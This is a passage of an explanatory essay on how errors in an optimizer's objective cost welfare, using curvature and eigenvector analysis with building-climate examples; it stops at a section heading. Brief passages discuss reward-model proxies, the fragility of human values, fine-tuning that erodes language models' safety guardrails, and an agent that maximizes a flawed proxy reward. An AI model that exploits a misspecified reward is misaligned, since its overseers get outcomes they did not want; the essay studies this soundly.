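# Uneven curvature in objectives: why some specification errors are cheap and others ruinous

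## What is a specification error, and how is its cost measured?

An optimizer is any procedure that searches a set of options for the one with the highest score. Portfolio software, the controller of a heating system and the training process behind a chatbot are all optimizers, and somebody has to write down the score for each. That score seldom matches exactly what the person wants, and the mismatch is called a specification error. Some specification errors do almost no harm and others ruin the result. Much of the difference comes from curvature, which is how quickly the slope of a function changes as a choice moves away from the best one, so the size of the error alone does not explain it.

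Let x be an outcome, described by one or more numbers. True utility, U, ranks outcomes as the people concerned would want them ranked, and its best outcome is x*. The optimizer instead receives a proxy objective, V, whose best outcome is x̂. A specification error is any difference between V and U. Its cost is the welfare loss, U(x*) − U(x̂), which is the true utility that people forgo because the optimizer maximized V instead of U.

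Research on AI uses the same scheme under several names. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) observe in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that the objectives people give to AI systems often cover only some of the attributes they care about. For language models, the usual proxy is a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to score an AI system's outputs. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) contrasts this proxy reward with a "gold" reward that captures a user's preferences perfectly. Its measure of the damage is a welfare loss, the gap in expected gold reward between a model optimally aligned to the gold reward and one optimally aligned to the proxy.

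### An example: heating, cooling and air

Building control is a convenient example because the choices are familiar and continuous, and researchers publish their objectives. The AI controller in *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) adjusts three settings: the temperature at which cooling starts (25–35 °C), the temperature at which heating starts (10–20 °C) and the intensity of ventilation. It learns by trial and error from a reward equal to minus the weighted sum of energy use (weight 0.1) and discomfort (weight 0.9).

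Few people's wishes about a building have exactly that form. The reward in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) counts discomfort only when a room's temperature is outside 20 to 26 °C. A room at 25.9 °C therefore scores as well on comfort as one at 23 °C, however humid or draughty it is. The researchers knew of a richer comfort index, but it needs sensors that their testbed lacked. Such gaps matter more when a learned controller replaces the ordinary feedback loop. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward must then supply everything that the loop's error signal used to supply.

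The weights in an objective are also hard to set, because the scale of energy use depends on the equipment and the type of building. Engineers often tune them by hand, and *Building2Building* (2026) describes a single set that would express the same trade-off across thousands of buildings as extremely hard to find, if it exists. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial. They then tested three control algorithms on a simulated house in Brussels, with twelve comfort weights from 0.02 to 2. At the lowest weights, the best plan under the proxy was not to heat at all. Over a two-week test, the house then accumulated 2,390 kelvin-hours outside its comfort bounds (one kelvin-hour is one degree for one hour), an average of about seven degrees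 at any given time. At a weight of 2, the total fell to between 6 and 14 kelvin-hours. The three algorithms differed by at most 2% in energy use at that weight, so the choice of weight mattered much more than the choice of algorithm.

### Why a small miss costs the square of its size

With a single choice x, the gradient of U is its slope, the utility gained per unit increase in x. With several choices, the gradient is a list of such slopes, one for each choice, and it points in the direction in which U rises fastest.

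If the best outcome x* is not at the edge of the allowed range, the gradient of U there is zero, so a small miss starts where U is flat. If U instead sloped upward to the left or right, a small step in that direction would improve the outcome, and x* would not be the best.

Write δ = x̂ − x* for the miss. Taylor's theorem approximates a smooth function near a point from its slope and its bend there:

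U(x* + δ) ≈ U(x*) + U′(x*)·δ + ½·U″(x*)·δ²

The middle term vanishes because the slope U′(x*) is zero. The second derivative U″ is the rate at which the slope changes, and at an ordinary peak it is negative. Let H = −U″(x*), so that a sharper peak has a larger H. The welfare loss is then approximately ½Hδ².

Thermal comfort is an example with real numbers. Engineers rate a room on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). The score predicts the average vote of a large group of people. *Influence of the Thermal Environment on Occupational Health and Safety*, a case study from the car industry, lists the six quantities used to calculate it: air temperature, radiant temperature, air speed, humidity, activity and clothing. The standard ISO 7730 converts the score s into a percentage of dissatisfied people. *Association of thermal perceptions, metabolic rate, clothing, and local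 skin temperature* gives the formula as 100 − 95·exp(−0.03353s⁴ − 0.2179s²). Suppose true utility is minus this percentage. The best score is then 0, where 5% of people are still dissatisfied, and H is about 41.4.

| Miss in comfort score | Dissatisfied | Extra, compared with the best setting | Estimate from ½Hδ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.3% | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 0.5 | 10.2% | 5.2 points | 5.2 points |
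| 1 | 26.1% | 21.1 points | 20.7 points |
| 2 | 76.8% | 71.8 points | 82.8 points |

Halving the miss from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the extra dissatisfaction to a quarter. Halving it again, to 0.125, leaves about a third of a point, too little for a building manager to notice. The estimate is close for misses up to 1 but too high at 2, where most people are already dissatisfied and the curve has to level off.

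Armstrong (2026), in *Information Requirements for Service Allocation and Aggregate Verification*, proves a two-sided bound that shows how far to trust the estimate. If the curvature of U stays between μ and L all the way from the best outcome to the chosen one, the loss lies between ½μδ² and ½Lδ². On the comfort scale, the curvature rises from 41.4 at a score of 0 to 43.2 at 0.5. The loss from a miss of 0.5 must therefore be between 5.17 and 5.41 points, and the actual loss is within that range.

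Because the miss enters as a square, its sign makes no difference. A controller that runs too warm in one room and too cold in the next does not break even, since both rooms lose. Shepard (2009) makes the point for investment in *Second Order Risk*: an investor who optimizes an approximate model of utility generally lands away from the true best portfolio, and every such departure is a loss. (Shepard's printed formula omits the factor ½, which does not affect the argument.)

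### Near-rational firms

Economists call a quantity first-order if it grows in proportion to the error and second-order if it grows with the square of the error. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen made the distinction prominent in macroeconomics with two papers in 1985. They wanted to explain why a change in the money supply affects output and employment, when fully rational firms would adjust their prices and leave both unchanged.

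Akerlof (2001) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Behavioral Macroeconomics and Macroeconomic Behavior*, that each firm's profit is flat near its best price. If the money supply rises by 5% and some firms keep their old prices, each of those firms loses an amount roughly proportional to 0.05 squared, or 0.0025, but total output changes in proportion to 0.05. Akerlof and Yellen called such firms "near-rational" because they lose so little by not optimizing perfectly. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* extends the idea to competitive markets, where it is enough that some firms expand hiring and production whenever demand rises.

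The asymmetry arises because a firm chooses its price to maximize its own profit, not national output. At that price, the slope of profit is zero, but the slope of output usually isn't. The square rule applies only to the quantity that x* maximizes. If U leaves out somebody's interests, a small miss can harm that person in proportion to the miss, and the welfare loss as defined above will not include that harm.

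A second-order loss can still be large, because the figure of 0.0025 is multiplied by half the curvature, H. With H = 2 the loss is 0.0025, and with H = 2,000 it is 2.5.

### Several choices at once

Suppose the building is an office in summer with two settings, the thermostat and the fan speed. Moving air cools people, so a warmer room with faster fans can feel much like a cooler room with slower ones. Raising both settings together barely changes comfort and mostly affects the electricity bill and the noise, but raising the temperature while slowing the fans soon makes the room stifling.

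True utility, plotted against temperature and fan speed, forms a long, narrow hill whose ridge runs diagonally, in the direction where both settings increase together. From the summit, utility falls slowly along the ridge and quickly across it.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this shape by showing how the slope in each setting changes as each setting moves. The curvature matrix H is minus the Hessian of U at x*, and it corresponds to the single number H above. In an invented example, temperature is measured in degrees and fan speed in notches, both from the best setting, and H has rows (5, −4) and (−4, 5). Each 5 is the curvature when only one setting changes. The −4 measures how the two settings interact. If the fans run one notch too fast, the best temperature rises by 0.8 degrees.

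Neither dial lies along the ridge, so the curvature of 5 along each dial describes the hill poorly. The eigenvectors of H describe it better. After a small step from the summit along an eigenvector, the steepest way up leads straight back to the summit. After a small step in any other direction on a narrow hill, the steepest way up points mostly at the ridge and only partly at the summit. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue, which is the curvature in that direction. In the office, one eigenvector is "warmer and faster", with eigenvalue 1, and the other is "warmer and slower", with eigenvalue 9. A direction with a large eigenvalue is called stiff, and one with a small eigenvalue is called flat, or "sloppy" in physics. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, which here is 9. Along either eigenvector, the one-dimensional rule holds with the eigenvalue in place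 of H.

These numbers depend on the units. If the manufacturer marked the fan dial in half-notches, the matrix, its eigenvalues and its eigenvectors would all change, even though the office would be the same. So to say that one direction is stiffer than another, we have to state how we are comparing a degree with a notch.

### Describing the error in the proxy

Two quantities describe the proxy V at the true optimum x*. The curvature matrix K is defined for V just as H is for U. The slope error g is the gradient of V, which would be zero if the proxy were correct.

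Slope errors usually come from wrong weights. In a building that trades comfort against energy, the slopes of the two terms cancel exactly at the true optimum when the weights are right. If one weight is wrong, they no longer cancel, and the slope left over is g. The optimizer follows g until it reaches a point where the slope of V is zero. With a single choice to make, that point is about g/K away from the true optimum.

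In the comfort scale example, U is minus the percentage dissatisfied. If a programmer adds an unwanted bonus for saving on cooling, worth 10.35 points for each unit of score on the warm side, the bonus is linear and has no curvature, so K equals H, or 41.4. The controller settles at a score of about 10.35/41.4 = 0.25, which leaves an extra 1.3% of the occupants dissatisfied. Halving the bonus would halve the displacement and reduce the harm to a quarter.

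*Adaptive Optimizers Can Get a Policy Ranking Wrong* (2026) proves this pattern in general for small disturbances of an objective with several variables. The optimum moves by a first-order amount, and the true value lost is second-order. But the value that the disturbed objective assigns to its own optimum is wrong by a first-order amount, so the reported score can be much further off than the decision. Shepard gives an extreme case, in which an investor chooses between two assets that both have a true risk of 10%, measured as a standard deviation, and always buys the one that looked safer in past data. The choice does no harm, because the assets are equally risky, but the investor's forecast of the risk averages 8.7%.

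A second kind of mistake is a target error, in which the proxy has the right shape but its peak is displaced by δ. For example, a programmer who assumes that everyone in the office wears a jacket will set the target temperature too low, even if the penalty for missing the target is correct. In a curvature mismatch, K differs from H. For example, between 20 and 26 °C the proxy's comfort term is flat, while the true percentage of dissatisfied people still varies with temperature. If g is zero and V still has a proper peak at x*, a curvature mismatch alone causes no loss, because the optimizer still ends up at x*. It matters when combined with a slope error, because K determines how far a given g moves the optimum.

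Until the discussion of where the local approximation fails, this analysis assumes that utility is smooth, that the best outcome is interior, and that errors are small enough for the curvature at x* to approximate the curvature over the whole error. Real controllers do not always meet these assumptions. The unheated house in Brussels was at the edge of its range, because a heat pump cannot run at less than zero power, and the slope of utility need not be zero at an edge.

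## Why does an error of the same size cost more in some directions than in others?

In the office with a thermostat and a fan dial, an error along the ridge does less harm than an error of the same size across it. We can calculate how much less by extending the formula ½Hδ² from a single choice to several.

### From the curvature matrix to the loss

Let δ now be a list of misses, one for each choice. The gradient term in Taylor's approximation vanishes at x*, as it did for a single choice, and the second-order term leaves

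welfare loss ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product comes out as a single number.

For the office, H has rows (5, −4) and (−4, 5). If the room is a degrees too warm and the fans are b notches too fast, the loss is ½(5a² − 8ab + 5b²). One degree too warm and one notch too fast gives a loss of 1, while one degree too warm and one notch too slow gives a loss of 9. The squared terms contribute 5 in both cases. The cross term, −4ab, subtracts 4 when the two errors offset each other and adds 4 when they compound.

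With ten choices there would be 45 such cross terms, but the eigenvectors remove them all. The entry of H for two choices is the same whichever choice comes first because, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out, second derivatives can be taken in either order. Such a symmetric matrix always has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, which we can take to have length 1. Any miss is then a sum of pieces along them, δ = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ. Multiplying by H stretches each piece by its own eigenvalue λ. When we then multiply by δᵀ, the products of different eigenvectors vanish, because perpendicular vectors have a product of zero. What remains is

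welfare loss ≈ ½(λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λₙcₙ²)

The total loss is therefore half the sum of each eigenvalue times the squared error along its eigenvector. By Pythagoras's theorem, these squared errors, c₁², c₂² and so on, add up to the squared length of the miss. So for a miss of a given length, the loss depends only on how that squared length divides among the eigenvectors. The loss is greatest when the whole miss lies along the stiffest direction and least when it lies along the flattest. A miss on the thermostat alone divides its squared length equally between the office's two eigenvectors, so the curvature along that dial is the average of 1 and 9, or 5.

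### A curvature matrix with eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01

Suppose that U depends on three choices and that H is diagonal, with entries 100, 1 and 0.01. Each choice is then an eigenvector.

| Eigenvalue | Loss from a miss of 0.1 | Miss that costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 10 |

If all three choices are off by 0.1, the total loss is 0.50505, and the first choice accounts for 99% of it. Halving the error in the first choice would reduce the loss by 0.375, while eliminating the other two errors would reduce it by only about 0.005.

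The points at which the loss equals 0.5 form a closed surface around x*, called a loss contour, like a line of equal height on a map. With two choices the contour is an ellipse, and with three it is an ellipsoid. Its axes lie along the eigenvectors, and a contour of loss ℓ extends √(2ℓ/λ) from the centre along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. Here those distances are 0.1, 1 and 10, as in the last column of the table. In centimetres, the contour would be roughly the size of a ruler 20 cm long, 2 cm wide and 2 mm thick. An optimizer can miss by several centimetres along the ruler's length and stay inside the contour, but a miss of just over a millimetre through its thickness falls outside.

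The condition number of this matrix is 100/0.01, or 10,000, which is the largest factor by which the losses from two equally long misses can differ. The contour's longest axis is only 100 times its shortest, because the length of each axis is inversely proportional to the square root of its eigenvalue. With a condition number of 1, the contours are spheres and only the length of the miss affects the loss. If one eigenvalue is exactly zero, the condition number is infinite and the formula predicts no loss in that direction. The actual loss there comes from the higher-order terms that the approximation leaves out.

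### Wentworth's toy model of human values

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, applied this picture to human values in early 2021, while discussing with Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, whether human value is "fragile". Value is fragile in this sense if a future shaped by slightly wrong values would be worth almost nothing, a claim that Katja Grace had questioned in *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019). Turner wanted to measure fragility by how much the worth of the final outcome changes when somebody perturbs the goals of the agents that produce it. Wentworth restated this as a comparison in which an agent maximizes an altered version of a utility function and the result is scored on the original. The shortfall is the welfare loss as defined here.

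Wentworth then proposed expanding utility to second order around the best state of the world. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the Hessian would show which changes to the world affect utility a little and which affect it a lot.

His model also limits which states of the world the agent can bring about, and these constraints can reverse the conclusion. If the reachable states near the best one differ from it only in directions with eigenvalues near zero, they are all nearly as good, and a mistake in the agent's goals does little damage. If the agent can also move the world in directions with large eigenvalues, a mistake that shifts its target in one of those directions does a lot of damage.

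The office shows how this works. Suppose the control panel links the two dials, so that the fans speed up by one notch whenever the temperature setting rises by one degree. The controller can then move only along the ridge, and a miss of one degree costs 1. If the panel instead slows the fans by one notch for each degree, perhaps to save electricity, the same miss costs 9. The occupants' preferences are identical in the two buildings. In general, if the reachable misses are the combinations δ = Bz, where the columns of B are the directions in which the agent can move, then the curvature that matters is BᵀHB and H itself can be much steeper or flatter. (This assumes that x* is itself reachable. If it isn't, the slope of U at the best reachable outcome may not be zero.)

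Wentworth said immediately that the toy model had "a very long list of problems" and conveyed only roughly what a proper account would involve, but he did not list the problems. One obvious problem is that a second-order expansion holds only near the optimum, whereas people who worry about fragile values usually have large errors in mind. The dependence on units is a separate problem that affects even the smallest errors.

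### Changing the units can swap the stiff and flat directions

Another invented room has a target temperature in degrees Celsius and a target relative humidity in percentage points. H is diagonal, with entries of 4 for temperature and 0.04 for humidity, so temperature is the stiff direction, with 100 times the curvature of humidity.

Suppose a second engineer records humidity as a fraction, writing 0.45 where the first wrote 45. One unit of humidity is now 100 times as large. Curvature scales with the square of the unit, so the entry for humidity rises by a factor of 10,000, from 0.04 to 400. Humidity is now the stiff direction, again by a factor of 100.

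| Quantity | Humidity in percentage points | Humidity as a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature for temperature | 4 | 4 |
| Curvature for humidity | 0.04 | 400 |
| Loss from a miss of one unit of humidity | 0.02 | 200 |
| Loss from a miss of ten percentage points | 2 | 2 |

Both engineers are describing the same room, and the last row confirms that the same physical error produces the same loss in both systems of units. They disagree about the stiff direction because they mean different things by "an error of the same size". One unit of humidity is a barely perceptible change for the first engineer, but for the second it is the difference between perfectly dry and saturated air, which is too large a change for the quadratic formula to hold. A third engineer who measured humidity in steps of ten percentage points would find a curvature of 4 for both settings and conclude that no direction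 is stiff.

If x = Ay, where y is the new set of coordinates and A is an invertible matrix, then a miss of δ in the new coordinates is a miss of Aδ in the old ones. The loss is ½(Aδ)ᵀH(Aδ) = ½ δᵀ(AᵀHA)δ, so the curvature matrix in the new coordinates is AᵀHA. This rule also holds for nonlinear changes of coordinates, such as recording air flow on a logarithmic scale, if A is the linear approximation of the change at x*, because the extra terms are multiplied by the slope of U, which is zero there.

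Unless A is a rotation or reflection, the eigenvalues generally change. If the office's fan dial is marked in half-notches, H has rows (5, −2) and (−2, 1.25), and its condition number rises from 9 to about 15. The stiff direction also changes, from slowing the fans by one notch for every degree of extra warmth to slowing them by about a fifth of a notch.

Physicists and biologists who fit models with many parameters have run into the same difficulty. They use the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly a model's predictions change as its parameters change. They call a model sloppy if the eigenvalues of this matrix are spread over a very wide range. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) points out that a linear change of parameters can turn this matrix into any positive definite matrix (one whose eigenvalues are all above zero) without changing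 the model's predictions. The same algebra applies to H. If all its eigenvalues are positive, a change of coordinates can give it any condition number from 1 upwards. An eigenvalue of exactly zero is an exception, because a direction with zero quadratic loss has zero loss in any coordinates.

In machine learning, the problem affects the popular idea that a neural network performs better on new data if training ends in a flat region. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, argue that nobody can firmly establish this link from the Hessian alone, because an arbitrary reparametrization alters the flatness but not the network's behaviour. Their simplest example multiplies every parameter by 3, which cuts every curvature from 2 to 2/9.

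Wentworth had raised the same objection about values roughly a year before the toy model, in a reply to Grace's post. He wrote that the main gap in the usual argument for fragility is that "distance" is "not a pre-defined concept". Two descriptions of a good future can be close together in human terms and far apart in an AI system's internal terms, or the reverse. He therefore wanted to ask which measures of distance make human values fragile, rather than whether they are fragile. The right measure would vary with the scenario. If one AI system gained control very quickly, the right measure would probably depend on which things that system treats as similar. In an economy of competing AI-run companies, outcomes might count as close if they were about equally profitable.

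Turner doubted that a measure of distance was enough, since one would also need to know how the perturbations arise. Wentworth replied that if we know which perturbations occur, or how probable each one is, we can calculate the damage without knowing what caused them. For small errors, Wentworth is right, and the calculation needs only one more matrix.

### Measuring errors by how large they are likely to be

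That matrix is the error covariance, Σ. When the errors average zero, each diagonal entry is the average squared error in one choice, and each off-diagonal entry is the average product of the errors in two choices, which is positive when those errors tend to have the same sign.

The loss ½ δᵀHδ is half the sum, over every pair of choices, of an entry of H times the product of the two misses. To find the average loss, replace each product of misses with its average, which is the matching entry of Σ. The result is

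expected welfare loss ≈ ½ tr(HΣ)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. The errors need not follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. If they have a systematic bias m, so that they average m instead of zero, and Σ describes the scatter around that average, the expected loss rises by ½ mᵀHm.

In the room with two targets, suppose the designer's errors have a standard deviation of half a degree for temperature and ten percentage points for humidity, and that the two are unrelated. Temperature then contributes ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5 to the expected loss, and humidity contributes ½ × 0.04 × 10² = 2. The engineer who measures humidity as a fraction gets the same contribution, ½ × 400 × 0.1² = 2. Humidity accounts for 80% of the expected loss in either unit, because switching to fractions multiplies the curvature by 10,000 and divides the squared error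 by the same factor.

We can rank directions when errors are correlated by measuring every miss in standard deviations. Write δ = Σ^½z, where Σ^½ is the matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself, and the components of z are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. The loss becomes ½ zᵀ(Σ^½HΣ^½)z. The eigenvalues of Σ^½HΣ^½ add up to tr(HΣ), so half of each is the part of the expected loss that comes from one direction. A large eigenvalue can come from steep utility, from large errors or from a moderate amount of both. The eigenvalues don't depend on the choice of units. In the room with two targets, they are 1 for temperature and 4 for humidity in either engineer's units.

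Correlations between errors can matter as much as the curvature itself. In the office, suppose the temperature error has a standard deviation of one degree and the fan speed error has a standard deviation of one notch.

| Correlation between the two errors | Expected loss along the flat direction | Expected loss along the stiff direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
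| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.225 | 1.2 |

A designer who overestimates how much warmth people like, and adds faster fans to make up for it, has positively correlated errors. At a correlation of 0.8, the two directions contribute equally even though one is nine times as stiff. At 0.95, most of the loss comes from the flat direction, simply because the errors along the stiff one are so small. (A slope error in the proxy can also make a flat direction expensive, by a different mechanism.)

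Other researchers have proposed much the same remedy. Kristiadi and colleagues write the measure of distance as an explicit matrix G, and prove that the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H stay the same under any change of coordinates if G is converted along with H. Setting G to Σ⁻¹, which measures distance in standard deviations of error, gives the eigenvalues of Σ^½HΣ^½. Dufresne, Harrington and Raman (2016), in *The geometry of sloppiness*, redefine sloppiness as a comparison between two measures of distance on parameter space, one from measurement noise and a reference measure that the modeller supplies. *Causal Geometry* (2020) adds a second matrix for how precisely someone can set each parameter. It notes that the usual analysis omits this matrix and so implicitly assumes that every parameter can be set with the same precision.

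The remedy depends on a good estimate of Σ, and the default assumption, that errors are equal and unrelated in every direction, can be badly wrong. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in language models while studying why fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task, often weakens its safety guardrails even when the task is as harmless as maths tutoring. The errors in their analysis are changes to the model's parameters, whereas those in the examples above are errors in outcomes, but the formula is the same. They define utility for a skill, such as refusing harmful requests, as the average log-probability that the model assigns to ideal responses. They assume the model is optimal at that skill before fine-tuning, so the slope is zero and the loss is ½ δᵀFδ, with the Fisher information matrix F in place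 of H.

Fine-tuning often makes a model less safe, though a random parameter change of the same size should hardly affect safety. If fine-tuning moved the parameters a distance η in a random direction, the expected loss would be η² tr(F)/2n, where n is the number of parameters. This is ½ tr(FΣ) with equal errors in every direction. Since n runs into the billions and only a few eigenvalues of F are large, such a change would almost entirely miss the stiff directions. Springer and colleagues explain the harm to safety by showing that the changes made by fine-tuning are not random. Even if the first steps avoid the stiff directions, the curvature of the new task's training objective can bend the path towards them. Under their conditions, the error along the stiff directions grows at least with the square of training time. The loss depends on the square of that error, so early in training it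 grows at least with the fourth power of training time, and doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16.

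## When does a flat direction become the dangerous one?

Missing the optimum by a given distance loses the least utility where true utility is flat. But people who write objectives usually choose weights, prices and bonuses rather than that distance, and the optimizer's search then determines how far the outcome moves. Where true utility is flat, it falls too little to offset much of the error in a weight, so a small mistake can move the outcome a long way.

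Springs behave similarly. Stretching a stiff spring by one centimetre takes more energy than stretching a soft one by the same distance. But if we hang the same weight from both, the soft spring stretches further and stores more energy. A target error is like the fixed stretch, and a slope error is like the fixed weight.

### Wrong weights do most harm where true utility is flat

Suppose the proxy is true utility plus an unwanted linear term:

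V(x) = U(x) + gᵀx

The linear term has no curvature, so V has the same curvature matrix as U. After a small move δ away from x*, the slope of U is about −Hδ. The optimizer stops where the slope of V is zero, which means that g − Hδ = 0. Solving for δ, and putting the answer into the loss formula ½ δᵀHδ, gives

displacement ≈ H⁻¹g

welfare loss ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g

The inverse H⁻¹ has the same eigenvectors as H, but each eigenvalue λ becomes 1/λ. A slope error of size g along one eigenvector therefore moves the outcome by g/λ and causes a loss of g²/(2λ).

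Let H be diagonal with entries 100 and 0.01, and let the slope error be 1 in each direction. The outcome moves by 0.01 in the stiff direction and by 100 in the flat one. The losses are 0.005 and 50, so the loss in the flat direction is 10,000 times as large.

Suppose a programmer overstates the savings from a warmer room in the office with a thermostat and a fan dial, which adds a false reward of 0.9 per degree. The controller sets the room half a degree too warm and the fans 0.4 notches too fast, even though the programmer made no mistake about the fans. The loss is 0.225, and 90% of it comes from the flat direction, "warmer and faster".

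A displacement of 100 may lie far outside the range where H describes true utility well. If utility falls more steeply further out, the optimizer stops sooner and the loss is smaller than the formula gives. If utility levels off, the optimizer may not stop until it reaches the edge of the range.

The comfort scale shows how abrupt this can be. With an unwanted bonus of 36 points per unit on the warm side, the proxy scores highest at about +0.85, where an additional 15% of the occupants are dissatisfied compared with the true optimum. This is close to the formula's 15.7%. With a bonus of 37, the proxy scores highest at +3, the hot end of the scale. An optimizer that searches the whole scale then leaves an additional 94% of the occupants dissatisfied, while the formula gives 16.5%. The jump occurs because the bonus keeps growing with the temperature, but the percentage dissatisfied cannot exceed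 100.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar jump in an invented task, where an agent can pass through an intermediate step on the way to a goal. The proxy reward matches the true reward except at the intermediate step, where it gives a twentieth of the reward for the goal. In this example, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays at the intermediate step.

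### Which errors are the same size?

A target error can also be written as a slope error. If the proxy has the right shape but its peak is off by δ, its slope at x* is Hδ, and ½ gᵀH⁻¹g becomes ½ δᵀHδ. The two formulas therefore give the same result for any particular proxy. They rank directions differently because ½ δᵀHδ is used to compare misses of equal length, while ½ gᵀH⁻¹g is used to compare slope errors of equal size.

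Which comparison is appropriate depends on how the mistakes arise. Someone who sets a target temperature from a faulty survey makes an error in degrees, whereas someone who gets the price of electricity wrong makes an error in slope. (An investor's errors in forecasting returns are also slope errors.)

Let Σ be the covariance of the misses and Γ the covariance of the slope errors. Then Σ = H⁻¹ΓH⁻¹, and the expected loss ½ tr(HΣ) becomes ½ tr(H⁻¹Γ). Every direction contributes equally to this loss when the typical miss is proportional to 1/√λ. Equal slope errors produce misses proportional to 1/λ, so flat directions contribute more, even though a miss of a given size adds less loss there.

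### When the proxy has the wrong curvature

So far, V and U have had the same curvature. In general, the proxy has a curvature matrix K of its own, and near x* it is approximately

V(x* + δ) ≈ V(x*) + gᵀδ − ½ δᵀKδ

If all the eigenvalues of K are positive, this expression is highest at δ = K⁻¹g. The loss still depends on true utility, so

welfare loss ≈ ½ gᵀK⁻¹HK⁻¹g

For a single choice, the loss is ½Hg²/K². The proxy's curvature, K, determines how far the outcome moves, and true utility's curvature, H, determines how much utility is lost for a given movement. Flat true utility is therefore never harmful in itself. It looks harmful when V = U + gᵀx only because the proxy is then flat in the same direction.

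The worst combination is a proxy that is flat in a direction where true utility curves sharply. If the true curvature is 100, the proxy curvature is 0.01 and the slope error is 1, the outcome moves by 1/0.01 = 100, and the loss is ½ × 100 × 100² = 500,000.

A curvature mismatch causes no loss when there is no slope error, but it could cause problems later if someone adds a term to the proxy that introduces a slope error.

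| Error in the proxy | Loss where U is stiff (100) | Loss where U is flat (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Target error of 1 | 50 | 0.005 |
| Slope error of 1, correct proxy curvature | 0.005 | 50 |
| Wrong proxy curvature, no slope error | 0 | 0 |
| Slope error of 1, proxy curvatures swapped (0.01 and 100) | 500,000 | 0.0000005 |

Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, derived a related formula while studying the harm that digital services do to the people around them. In their setup, a service provider maximizes a combination of its own profit and a flawed measure of social benefit. They estimate how quickly true social benefit would rise if a little of the correct measure replaced the flawed one. This rate is the negative of an inverse Hessian multiplied on both sides by the gradient of true benefit. The Hessian is that of the objective the provider actually optimizes, so it corresponds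 to K. They conclude that the harm grows roughly with the square of the error. Their formula also implies that an error of a given size does more harm where the provider's objective is flat.

Statisticians also have to consider both how much an error matters and how easy it is to make when they replace an exact probability distribution with a simpler one and base a decision on it. *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation* (Plummer, 2026) uses one matrix for the penalty for moving the decision and another for the information needed to move it, and ranks directions by the ratio. Suppose a statistician is estimating an average and the penalty is the squared error. A one-unit error then has a penalty of 1, whatever the standard deviation of the approximate distribution. If that standard deviation is 1, shifting the estimate by one unit takes 0.5 units of information. If it is 10, the same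 shift takes only 0.005, so the estimate is much easier to get wrong.

### Constraints can remove a flat direction

Many companies predict their costs and then use a solver to choose the cheapest plan. If the predicted costs enter the solver's objective as a linear term, the prediction error is a slope error. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) analyse this arrangement in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*. They measure the harm by regret, the extra true cost of acting on the predictions, which is the same as the welfare loss.

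Lee and colleagues find that when no constraint binds, the gradient of regret with respect to the predicted costs is the prediction error multiplied by H⁻¹. This multiplication amplifies error in flat directions and suppresses it in steep ones, as the formula ½ gᵀH⁻¹g implies. When constraints bind, a projection removes the part of the error that only pushes against them. Lee and colleagues used this result to train prediction models. In tests that included a real quadratic problem, their method led to better decisions than the alternatives they compared it with.

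The office's two control panels show how constraints can change the loss from an error. A target error of one degree produces a loss of 1 with the panel that speeds up the fans as the temperature rises, and 9 with the panel that slows them. With the false reward of 0.9 per degree, the first panel does worse. It lets the temperature drift by 0.45 degrees, for a loss of 0.2025, while the second lets it drift by only 0.05 degrees, for a loss of 0.0225.

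Some slope errors have no effect. If the programmer overvalues warmth and undervalues fan speed by the same amount, the two errors cancel on the first panel, because that panel can't move the two settings in opposite directions.

### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

A proxy that omits an attribute has no slope or curvature along that attribute. If the attribute doesn't compete for resources with anything the proxy rewards, the optimizer gains nothing by changing it, and its final value depends on chance or on the default setting. Usually, however, money, energy or time spent on the omitted attribute could go to something the proxy rewards.

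Suppose an office has 10 kilowatts to divide between cooling and fresh air, and true utility is the natural logarithm of the cooling power plus the natural logarithm of the ventilation power. The best split is 5 and 5. The proxy is the logarithm of the cooling power alone. Each kilowatt moved from air to cooling then raises the proxy, with a slope of 0.2 at the best split. The proxy's curvature in that direction is 0.04, half the true curvature of 0.08. According to the local formula, the optimizer moves 0.2/0.04 = 5 kilowatts, which is all the power for ventilation, and the loss is 1. In fact the loss has no limit, because the logarithm falls without limit as the ventilation power approaches zero. If the proxy were simply the number of kilowatts spent on cooling, its curvature would be zero and the formula would give an infinite displacement. (A regularizer can supply some of the missing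 curvature.)

Omissions often affect people who do not use the product. Kulynych and colleagues describe a home-sharing service that could treat its guests fairly and still disrupt the surrounding neighbourhoods, because its objective covers only its users.

### A model in which every omission can be ruinous

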